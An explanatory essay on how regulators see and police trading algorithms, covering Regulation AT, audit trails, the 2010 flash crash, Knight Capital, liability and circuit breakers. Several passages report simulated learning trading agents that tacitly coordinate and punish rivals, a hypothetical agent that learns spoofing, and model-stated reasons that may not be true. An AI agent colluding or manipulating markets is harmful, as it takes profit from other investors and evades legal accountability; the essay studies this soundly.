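### The fight over Regulation AT

In late 2015 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, tried to make it easier for the government to see trading code. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT, proposed new risk controls and a registration requirement for more trading firms. It covered trading algorithms whether they followed fixed rules or learned.

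Each firm would also have had to keep a "source code repository" recording who made each important change, when and why. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected it on request, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*, which called code "the lifeblood of an automated trading firm". *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015), from the farm news service DTN, reported that the government at the time needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge.

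The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, said that firms of any size could affect the market. Commissioner Sharon Bowen asked whether the agency should go further and broaden its definition of algorithmic trading, according to a summary of the meeting by DSG (2015), a Washington consultancy. The third commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, objected to the code provisions, saying he knew of no other industry where the government could get a firm's intellectual property and future plans so easily.

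Most of the industry agreed with him. Some firms also pointed out that they rented their trading software and had never seen its code. Trading Technologies, a supplier, said regulators could understand how software worked without reading the code, and that tests should focus on what a program did.

The CFTC softened its demands for trading firms' code in a revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). It said that commenters might have misunderstood the first version, and that it had never meant firms to hand over all their code routinely. Firms would still have to preserve their code and related records, but the CFTC could obtain them only through a subpoena or a "special call", which the commissioners, rather than their staff, would have to approve. A new minimum trading volume would have limited the rules to about 120 firms, whereas some commenters had estimated that the first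 version would force thousands to register.

The revision did not satisfy the firms that rented their software from suppliers. These firms could rely on a supplier's written assurance that the supplier had tested the program properly. But if the CFTC demanded the code, they would have to produce it, even though they might have no way to make the supplier cooperate.

Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, argued against the revision. The CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, and the owner could contest what it had to surrender and when. A special call would remove that opportunity without saving time, because both required a vote by the commissioners. He also warned that staff who obtained code to oversee the market could pass it to colleagues who prosecute firms.

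His other main worry was theft. Hackers had recently broken into several government agencies, and an attack had crashed the CFTC's own servers hours after the agency gave notice of the revised proposal. He suggested that the agency could make a promise missing from the proposal, to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterwards.

The objection about security is convincing, since the CFTC could have written these safeguards into the rule. Giancarlo's argument that foreign governments would copy the rule is weaker. He said himself that China had already tried to demand code from US technology firms, so it hardly needed the precedent.

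Supporters had a better answer to his point about subpoenas than the agency's critics acknowledged. Investigators cannot use a subpoena to get a version of a program that nobody kept. After a crash, they may need the exact version that was running that day, and the firm may have changed the program many times since. The duty to preserve code addressed this problem, and the CFTC could have adopted it while still requiring a subpoena to see the code.

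Giancarlo took charge of the CFTC in January 2017, and the agency never adopted the rule. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020). In its notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC also rejected any future plan to make firms reveal code without a subpoena. Tarbert criticised the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He argued that a detailed list of controls would soon be outdated, and that exchanges understood the risks on their own systems better than the regulator did.

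In December 2020, the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges in place of the rule. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) summarised them as requiring exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The principles leave exchanges free to adapt as technology changes, but they don't require trading firms to preserve their code. An exchange can see the orders a program sends it, but usually not the program itself or what it does elsewhere.

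### What authorities can see now

Regulators have the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for US shares and share options from every exchange and broker. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the flash crash of May 2010, but the exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes it as the only source of order-level information that covers all these markets.

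Brokers report each time they receive, pass on, change or cancel an order, and exchanges report what happens after the order reaches them. The CAT's operator links the reports on each order under one number, so a regulator can follow the order from start to finish. An older system that regulators still use records only completed trades, so it is of little use against spoofing, where the cancelled orders matter most.

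The CAT gives each customer an anonymous code, which lets a regulator follow one customer's trading through several brokers. It no longer collects customers' names, so a regulator who wants to know who the customer is has to ask a broker.

The audit trail's size has made it expensive. In 2016 planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual costs of about $56 million, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved cost-saving changes that let the operators delete data more than three years old, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan* (2026). Investigations can take longer than that. US authorities charged the spoofer Navinder Sarao almost five years after the 2010 crash.

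On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and industry bodies that own it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges must keep reporting in the meantime, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

The CAT does not cover futures, which the CFTC oversees. If the 2010 crash happened again, investigators would still have to combine separate records to follow it from E-mini futures into shares. But they would have a much better record of the shares than in 2010, when the two agencies took almost five months to publish their findings.

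The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, gives regulators more information about the programs themselves. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator, which can then ask for a description of its strategies, the limits on its programs and the details of its tests. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones.

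When a firm in the EU reports a trade, it must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the one that carried it out. Each algorithm needs its own identifier, which the firm cannot reuse for another. Suppose one program at a firm sells 5,000 shares during a crash while another buys 5,000. The firm's trades net to zero, but the identifiers show that one of its programs was selling as prices fell.

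Each firm chooses these identifiers itself, so they don't show whether two firms have rented the same program or rely on the same AI model. They also don't show whether a program learns. The rules tie an identifier to a set of code or a trading strategy, and it isn't obvious when a retrained model counts as a new strategy.

India has gone further with trading programs for small investors. In February 2025 its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, published a framework that makes brokers responsible for these programs and requires exchanges to register them. Each order from a registered program carries an identifier from the exchange. In principle, an exchange can use the identifiers to add up the orders that one popular program sends for many customers. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders per second,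 a threshold the exchanges set. After several delays, the framework took effect for all brokers in April 2026.

The Indian rules distinguish programs whose logic the user can see and reproduce from "black box" programs, whose logic is hidden. Anyone who sells a black-box program must register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining the program, and register the program again if its logic changes. This works for a program with fixed logic, but one that keeps learning changes its logic with every update, so the rules, read literally, would require its seller to register it again each time.

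### What happened, what was built, and why

Order-level data, code and logs answer different questions, and a regulator that has one may still be unable to answer the others:

| Question | Record | Fixed-rule program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the program do? | Order-level data | Every order, change and cancellation | The same |
| What did its makers build it to do? | Code and settings | Its trading rule | How it learns, what it sees and any fixed limits, but not the strategy it learned |
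| Why did it act at that moment? | Logs of inputs and decisions; tests on a saved copy | Which condition triggered the order | What it saw, and how its order changes when the inputs do |

Suppose firm A sells shares and firm B sells 4 milliseconds later. Order-level data can show who went first if the clocks are accurate enough. US rules allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so the brokers' reports alone could not show which firm sold first. The exchange's own clock could, if both orders went to the same exchange.

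Even then, B may not have reacted to A, because both firms' programs might have responded to a fall in futures. An investigator might find from B's code that the program sells after either event, and B's log would show which one it detected. The investigator could also rerun B's program on the same inputs without A's sale. If the program still sold, A's sale was not necessary to trigger B's.

Code alone is much less informative when the program's behaviour comes from training. Suppose a program calculates

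score = w × (price change in the last minute)

and buys if the score is positive or sells if it is negative. If the price falls by 2% and training has set w to 1, the score is −2 and the program sells. If training has set w to −1, the score is 2 and it buys. The code is identical in both cases, but one program deepens a crash and the other helps to stop it. In a neural network, there may be millions of numbers like w, and few of them mean anything individually.

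The Q-learning programs that Dou and colleagues studied had no instruction in their code to punish a rival, so a regulator who read only the code could not have predicted that some of them would learn to do so.

A learning program's code can show what the program is rewarded for, which prices it sees and how large an order it may place, but its settings may be stored elsewhere. In 2016 the CFTC asked firms whether they kept such settings in their code or their log files, and how they would record a program built into a chip.

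An investigator has to test a trained model to find out what it does, for example by lowering one price in its inputs and checking whether its order changes. This requires a copy of the model as it was during the crash, along with the inputs it received and any random numbers it used. If the model kept learning after the crash and nobody saved a copy, that version is gone. A firm that rents a language model may never have had a copy. The model's written reason for an order may also not be the true one. Tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try.

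Full access to one firm would still not explain an event that several firms caused together. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a simple case from 2011, in which two booksellers on Amazon used fixed rules to set the price of the same book. One seller's program charged 0.9963 times the other's price, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered it. Each day, the two rules together multiplied the price by

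0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

The price eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and someone with only the first seller's code could not have predicted the rise. If the second seller had instead charged 1.003 times its rival's price, the product of the two multipliers would have been slightly below 1, and the price would have drifted down.

Unlike the booksellers, trading programs usually cannot identify whose price they are reacting to. After a crash, a regulator would probably learn more from several firms' logs of the same few minutes than from one firm's entire code.

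### Would a register or licence help?

Chiodo and Müller call events like the booksellers' price spiral "algorithmic collisions". They propose a register of important algorithms, licences for the people or companies that build and run them, and automatic shut-offs for programs that behave abnormally. They present these as early ideas for many industries, not a detailed plan for financial markets.

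The proposed register would describe what each system does, who controls it and where it operates. Its proposers accept that most companies would object to revealing trade secrets and that listing every algorithm would be impossible, so they would start with the riskiest. They also want smaller companies to be able to consult the register. But in trading, even a partial description could help rivals copy a strategy or trade against it. A confidential register, closer to what MiFID II allows regulators to collect, would avoid this.

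The argument for a partial register rests on counting the pairs of systems that could collide. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs. If regulators dealt with ten of the systems, only 45 pairs would remain among the other ten, so dealing with half the systems would remove about three-quarters of the possible collisions.

This assumes that dealing with a system makes all its interactions safe, but listing a system in a register doesn't do that. Counting pairs also misses dangers that appear only in larger groups. In the earlier example, twelve programs each feed back 0.09 of any fall in price. Any two of them look harmless together, but all twelve make the price fall without limit. A register would help with this only if it recorded how strongly each program responds to a fall.

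Licensing could cover people whom a register of large systems would miss, such as the river researcher who built a trading program in six days. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe design, and could lose their licence if their program caused harm. The test might prevent careless mistakes, but applicants still would not know what their rivals' programs would do. The threat of losing a licence would also be weak if investigators could not tell whose program caused the harm.

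Automatic shut-offs would act quickly, without a person having to intervene. Chiodo and Müller argue that only one of the interacting programs needs an effective shut-off. That was true of the booksellers, whose spiral ended when one of them switched off its program. But if one of the twelve trading programs stopped, the other eleven would still feed back 0.99 of any fall and could make it a hundred times larger. Stopping a market maker's program could even make a crash worse by removing its bids, as happened in US shares in 2010.

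The limits would also have to suit each firm. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty program traded about $29 million a minute in 2012. In 2010, the fund company deliberately sold about $200 million of futures a minute. A limit high enough to allow that sale would not have stopped Knight, and a limit of $1 million would block many ordinary large orders.

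## Who has been held responsible?

US authorities have punished one person for his part in the crash of 6 May 2010, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. Police arrested him almost five years after the crash, and researchers still dispute whether his orders contributed much to it. Regulators have found it much easier to assign blame when one firm's program or one mistyped order caused the damage.

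All of these cases involve fixed-rule programs, orders entered by hand, or both. No regulator is publicly known to have punished a firm for coordination that its AI trading agents learned by themselves. Judging how the law would treat such agents means applying existing legal tests to behaviour that researchers have seen only in simulations.

### The trader in the bedroom

The official report on the crash came out almost five months later and did not mention Navinder Sarao, although he was one of the world's biggest traders in S&P 500 futures. Prosecutors first charged him in February 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. London police arrested him that April, and a US grand jury indicted him on 22 counts in September. Britain extradited him in November 2016, and two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud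 and one of spoofing.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao's main program typically placed five large sell orders at consecutive prices, the nearest at least two price steps above the best ask. When the best ask moved, the program usually moved all five orders within half a second, so they stayed out of buyers' reach. Sarao could then buy from traders who lowered their prices in response to these orders.

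A second program placed orders closer to the best price. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind Sarao at the same price, the program added one contract to his order, which sent the order to the back. He also placed and cancelled large orders by hand. Between January 2009 and April 2014 he made at least $12.87 million from these methods, about three-quarters of it with the first program.

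On the day of the crash, that program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). It changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Before Sarao cancelled them, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

The spoofing count concerned 10 March 2014, when Sarao placed five orders for 300 contracts each and cancelled them all about an hour and a half later. The specific US ban on spoofing in futures did not take effect until July 2011, and the CFTC's civil case relied on the older offence of manipulation for 6 May 2010.

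The civil settlement required Sarao to pay more than $38 million, including the $12.87 million he had made, and banned him from trading for life. In the criminal case, the sentencing guidelines range was 78 to 97 months in prison, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison*. Sarao had already spent four months in a London jail. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). She cited his acceptance of responsibility, his agreement to give up the money and his help with other spoofing cases.

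### How much did his orders matter?

According to the CFTC, Sarao's orders helped make the order book lopsided, the imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, and that loss, along with other events, contributed to the crash. Sarao admitted this in the settlement. His admission is good evidence of what he did and why, but he could not have known how other firms' programs responded to his orders.

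The timing also raises doubts, because Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. The orders could still have weakened the market before then.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the effect of such orders in a draft paper, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. They used E-mini order books from 34 days to measure how prices moved in the five seconds after sell orders outnumbered buy orders. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's preferred distance from the best price lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). E-minis fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the low.

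His orders stayed in the book much longer than five seconds. But even if the effect had repeated every five seconds for the whole time his program ran, it would have totaled only about 0.4%. The order book was also about as lopsided on several days in late April and early May, and the market did not crash on those days.

An average over 34 days may understate what the same orders could do in a fragile market. Experts working for the government had found that imbalances far from the best price did affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues also accept that other firms' programs might have been reading those distant orders and that this might have driven slower traders away, a possibility nobody can now disprove. Still, the direct evidence suggests Sarao's orders were a small cause at most.

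Aldrich and colleagues add that even if the market would not have crashed without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that result. This matters in law because US sentencing guidelines consider the financial harm an offender could reasonably have foreseen, as World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explains. Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether he had helped cause the crash.

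No authority is publicly known to have charged the fund company that sold 75,000 E-minis, or any high-frequency firm, over their trading in the crash. The fund company was hedging shares it owned and wanted its orders to trade. Selling without a price limit may be careless, but it isn't deceptive. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that such firms may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble, although very few can have been as large or as fast. The high-frequency firms were buying and quickly reselling, which was their normal business.

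The authorities therefore punished the trader who deceived others, although the fund company's sale probably did more to move prices.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order against the firm, traces the failure that followed:

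1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when to stop, and did not test the function again.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed the new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
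4. The new software used a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code started up and kept sending orders, because it could no longer tell that the customers' orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and about $3.15 billion short, and lost more than $460 million on them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

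The firm had missed several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders once the account passed it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, so those began running the old code too.

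The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight Capital in its first case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC attributed to a drafting error. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

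### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. An input error created a basket worth $444 billion instead, according to the FCA. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an execution algorithm. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges. The trader could override pop-up warnings, according to a summary by Better Regulation, a legal information service.

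Two regulators fined the bank in May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, for failures of care, management and trading controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, imposed another £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024), citing a rule that requires effective controls on algorithmic trading. This was the first time it had enforced its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority.

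In both cases, the unwanted orders came from a single firm, and regulators could trace how they arose from that firm's own records. The regulators had to show that the firm's controls were inadequate, but not that anyone meant to move prices or that the firm alone had caused every price change. They did not need to examine any rival's program, because the mistake would have been just as clear however other traders had behaved. A second technician could have found the missing software at Knight, and a hard limit on order size could have stopped Citigroup's basket.

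### Intent, agreement and control

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades, as the CFTC (2017) explained in an earlier case against Citigroup. Cancelled orders alone are weak evidence of intent, but Sarao's programs made his intent much easier to prove, because a trader who wants to sell has no obvious reason to write a program that moves the order away whenever a buyer comes near.

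Suppose instead that a reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error that it can buy at lower prices after placing and cancelling large sell orders. Its orders might look like Sarao's, but its owner may have asked only for profit, and its code contains no instruction to deceive anyone. A US authority would probably have to show that someone at the firm meant to use the tactic, for example because staff noticed it and let the program continue. The CFTC's separate ban on manipulative devices also covers reckless conduct, which is easier to prove. European Union law goes further and can treat orders that send false signals about supply or demand as manipulation even if nobody intended this.

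None of these rules fits the restrained trading that programs learned in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. The programs' orders were genuine and were executed, and a trader has no general duty to trade as much as possible.

Antitrust law seems closer to the problem, since the programs earned extra profit at other investors' expense, but its ban on cartels depends on an agreement between rivals. A firm may generally watch its rivals' prices and decide by itself to compete less aggressively without breaking the law. In the 2023 draft of their paper, Dou and colleagues note that their programs earned the extra profit without the explicit communication or coordination that would break conventional antitrust rules.

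A shared supplier could make an agreement easier to prove. In a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, rivals coordinate through a company they all deal with instead of directly. The draft compares the programs' shared learning error to such a cartel, but the comparison is strained because no supplier in the simulation arranged anything and neither program's restraint depended on the other's. If a real supplier sold rival firms the same program and assured each of them that the others would also trade with restraint, investigators would have much better evidence of an agreement.

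A firm can violate the market access rule without intending to or agreeing anything with other firms. The SEC called Knight's violations "willful", which in US securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. But the controls the rule specifies mostly concern a firm's own orders and finances. Programs that trade less aggressively to keep their profits high wouldn't send mistaken orders or exceed any limits. In a crash, ten firms could each stay within their limits while their combined selling overwhelmed the market.

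A regulator could try to apply the rule more broadly, since its stated aims include the stability of the financial system. The regulator would then have to explain which controls were reasonable for a danger that depends on rivals' secret programs.

### Who should pay?

The case for relying on existing duties is strongest where a firm could have noticed the problem. In 2017 Citigroup paid $25 million, partly for failing to supervise five traders who placed more than 2,500 spoof orders over 18 months. A regulator could similarly argue that a firm has failed to supervise a program if it lets the program place and cancel large orders for months without asking why this makes money.

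Existing duties seem less adequate for coordination than for crashes because firms have different incentives. Knight lost about 38 times as much from its mistake as it paid to the SEC, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent another. Programs that coordinate make money for their owners, so staff have little reason to investigate them. Duties on senior managers could help, but the SEC penalized Knight as a firm, and British regulators did the same to Citigroup over its error. These cases give little indication of whether an executive would be held responsible for something a program had learned.

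Strict liability would make firms pay for harm they caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Nobody would need to prove intent or poor controls, and firms would have a reason to look for dangers that regulators had not thought of. The difficulty is deciding how much each firm owes when several caused the harm together.

Suppose an outside sale lowers the price by 1%, and firms A and B each have a program that feeds back 0.4 of any fall. Each percentage point beyond the first costs other investors $30 million:

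| Programs in the market | Total fall | Cost to other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | None |
| A or B alone | 1.67% | $20 million |
| A and B together | 5% | $120 million |

If a court splits the $120 million of harm equally between the two firms, each pays $60 million. But other investors would have lost $100 million less if either firm had kept its program out of the market, so a $60 million bill gives each firm too little reason to fix its program. If the court instead makes each firm pay $100 million, it collects $200 million for $120 million of harm. Firms facing such bills might stop trading in fragile markets, including firms whose bids would have helped.

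A court would also have to decide whether a market maker that stopped buying had contributed to a crash. Holding it liable would in effect require market makers to keep buying during a panic.

The remaining view is that no one is at fault if every program acted lawfully. Aldrich and colleagues come close to this view in suggesting that any of millions of actions on 6 May 2010, including Sarao's, could have unforeseeably set off the crash. This defence is reasonable the first time a particular interaction causes harm, but it is weaker once firms have had a warning. The SEC criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier error, in which it had traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Similarly, a fund that now sold $4 billion of futures with no price limit in a thin market could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

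The most practical option is probably to extend the duty of control to group effects that firms know about or have been warned of. Strict liability is harder to justify for crashes because the cost is hard to divide. For learned coordination, an authority might instead take back the extra profit, as the CFTC did with Sarao's gains, but it would have to estimate what the programs would have earned by competing. Dou and colleagues could calculate this for their simulated market, but in a real market the estimate would be open to dispute.

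### What full disclosure would settle

Disclosure established what Sarao had done and why, but his contribution to the crash is still in dispute. In 2014 he told British regulators that he "rarely" placed orders of this kind, but trading records showed nearly 20,000 of them. Investigators eventually had his orders, his methods and his confession.

Some of the missing evidence is in the rules of the other programs trading that day, which analysts cannot access, as Aldrich and colleagues point out. If none of those rules took into account sell orders several steps from the best price, Sarao's layered orders could have had little effect on the programs.

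Aldrich and colleagues found that for about three and a half minutes, starting shortly before 2:43 p.m., some off-exchange trades in the SPY index fund reached the public price feed up to 90 seconds late, without being marked as late. A program that relied on the feed would have received prices that jumped between old and current values, and might have stopped trading. But the delays could also have resulted from the heavy trading. Firms' records of which feeds each program used, and why it withdrew, could also help show whether the delays drove programs out of the market.

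Disclosure would not settle how to divide the blame. In the example of firms A and B, the court already knows both programs' rules and the exact cost of the crash, but it still has to choose how to divide that cost between the firms.

With more programs, it may be impossible to single out anyone. Suppose fourteen programs each feed back 0.09 of any fall, or 1.26 in total, so that a small fall grows without limit. If any one of them had stayed out, the other thirteen would still have fed back 1.17, which is enough for the fall to keep growing. Each owner could therefore prove that the crash would have happened without its program, although the fourteen together caused it.

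Chance also makes it difficult to assign responsibility. Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market of fixed-rule traders, then added selling pressure modelled on the fund company's. In one version, the selling raised the number of crashes from 11 to 22 in every 100 runs, so it made crashes more likely, but they also happened without it. Researchers can't rerun 6 May 2010 without the seller, as they can with a simulation, to see whether the market would have crashed anyway.

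Secrecy is therefore a large part of why it is hard to find out which programs reacted to what. Joint causation probably matters more in deciding who should pay, although this judgement rests heavily on one well-studied crash. For learned coordination, the law is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. If investigators could examine trained programs like those of Dou and colleagues, they could find the punishments that keep profits high but no agreement between the firms, because there was none.

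## What can stop a crash or make one less likely?

Exchanges, brokers and regulators use several safeguards against crashes, each of which interrupts a different step in a feedback loop. They designed these safeguards for markets where people and fixed-rule programs trade, and nearly all the evidence on how well the safeguards work comes from such markets. Central bankers have also been asking whether AI trading agents need separate safeguards.

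| Safeguard | What it does | Loop it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange pause | Stops trading in one product for seconds or minutes | Withdrawn offers, by giving buyers time to place bids |
| Price bands | Block trades too far from a share's recent price | Stop-loss and other sales into an empty order book |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares | Forced sales and trend following across many shares |
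| Pre-trade limit | Rejects orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced | Selling tied to volume, and runaway orders from faulty programs |
| Kill switch | Cancels a trader's waiting orders and blocks new ones | One program's or firm's part in any loop |
| Batch auction | Collects orders for a fraction of a second and fills them at one price | Withdrawn offers caused by the risk of reacting too slowly |

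### Pauses and price bands

A trading pause gives buyers time to place bids. If they do, the remaining sales move the price less, even though the pause doesn't change how much anyone wants to sell. This seems to have happened during the five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010, although the price might have been about to turn anyway.

Since 2013, US exchanges have also applied price bands to individual shares. The bands lie 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones. If shares offered at the lower band remain unsold for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes and restarts it with an auction.

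Price bands stop a large company's share from trading more than 5% below its average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, a panicked seller's order waits at $95 instead of reaching a bid of one cent. Such bands would have prevented most of the trades that exchanges cancelled after the 2010 crash. But the bands move with the average, so they don't stop a steady fall. If a price drops by 1% a minute, the five-minute average is only about 2.5% above it, and the share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a pause in trading.

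Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, used Nasdaq order books to study the pauses in the trading of single shares that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth. But after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between bids and asks was wider.

### Halting the whole market

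US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Index futures stop at the same time as shares. A halt gives a fund that has borrowed money time to find cash or negotiate with its bank before it has to sell.

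Most flash crashes are too small to reach these thresholds. Even the 2010 flash crash did not reach the first threshold, which was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The halts have mattered more when prices fell in response to real news. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered halts on four days, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them.

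A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that these halts had calmed the market as intended. But some of its members run the halts, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without a halt.

### When halts disrupt prices: 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in China. The SEC's research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the pauses were in funds.

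Arbitrageurs normally keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do this safely if some of those shares have stopped trading. Suppose paused shares make up a fifth of a fund's value and might reopen anywhere between 5% and 25% lower. The fund's value is then uncertain by about 4%, so a cautious arbitrageur bids only at the lowest value the fund might have, or doesn't bid.

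Some funds fell much further than their holdings. One that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40%, although the index never fell more than 5.3% that day. The price bands then slowed the recovery, because a fund trading far below the value of its holdings could rise only as far as the upper band before trading paused again. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen shares after a pause, partly to let prices move further in the reopening auction.

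Missing prices also affected the trigger for a market-wide halt. Many shares had not yet opened, so the index still included their prices from the previous Friday and understated the market's fall. SPY, the fund that tracks the index, fell 7.8%, though this may have overstated the fall. A drop that large in the index would have halted the whole market.

### When a halt hastens selling: China, January 2016

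China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the second threshold about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

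An approaching trading halt can speed up selling because investors fear being unable to sell once it begins. Suppose the index is down 4.5%, and an investor who needs cash today thinks there is a 50% chance that the market will close before she can sell. If being stuck overnight would cost her another 4%, waiting has an expected cost of 2%. She'll sell now even if she has to accept a price 1% lower. Her sale pushes the index towards the threshold for a halt, which gives other investors more reason to sell quickly. The safeguard can therefore create its own feedback loop, which economists call the magnet effect.

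*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model. As the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

The small gap between China's thresholds made this worse. If each fall of one percentage point leads to a further fall of 0.6 points, a new fall of 0.8 points after trading reopens grows to 2 points, enough to close the market. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, so with the same feedback it would take a new fall of 2.4 points to get from the first to the second. The working group on March 2020 found little sign of a magnet effect in US trading.

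Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index lost about 6% on 26 January, almost three weeks after the circuit breaker was removed. Small investors did most of the trading, so the episode is mainly evidence about people. A fixed-rule program would rush to sell before a halt only if its rule took account of the threshold. An AI trading agent might learn to do so if halts had left it unable to sell during training.

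### Limits and switches at the firm

Brokers' computers check orders before sending them to an exchange and can reject any that are too large, priced too far from the market, or likely to take a customer past a credit limit. The US market access rule made these checks mandatory and stopped some customers from sending unchecked orders through a broker's connection. European Union rules also require firms to limit how many messages their programs send and how many times a strategy can repeat before a person has to re-enable it.

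A limit on selling speed can break the loop between selling and volume, since a program that has reached its limit can't sell faster when others trade more. A limit of 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the fund company's 2010 sale over 75 minutes instead of about 20. But a broker that sets limits only to catch mistakes would probably have allowed the faster sale, because it was deliberate.

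Kill switches are most useful when a limit has failed. European Union rules require every firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once. Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $10 million a minute on average, so cutting it off after five minutes instead of 45 could have saved most of the money. The firm would still have had to sell the positions it had already built up.

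Limits and kill switches work the same way whether a program follows fixed rules or has learned its behaviour, but each covers only one firm or program.

### Ending the race for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges use frequent batch auctions. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, as they arrive. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills as many as it can at a single price.

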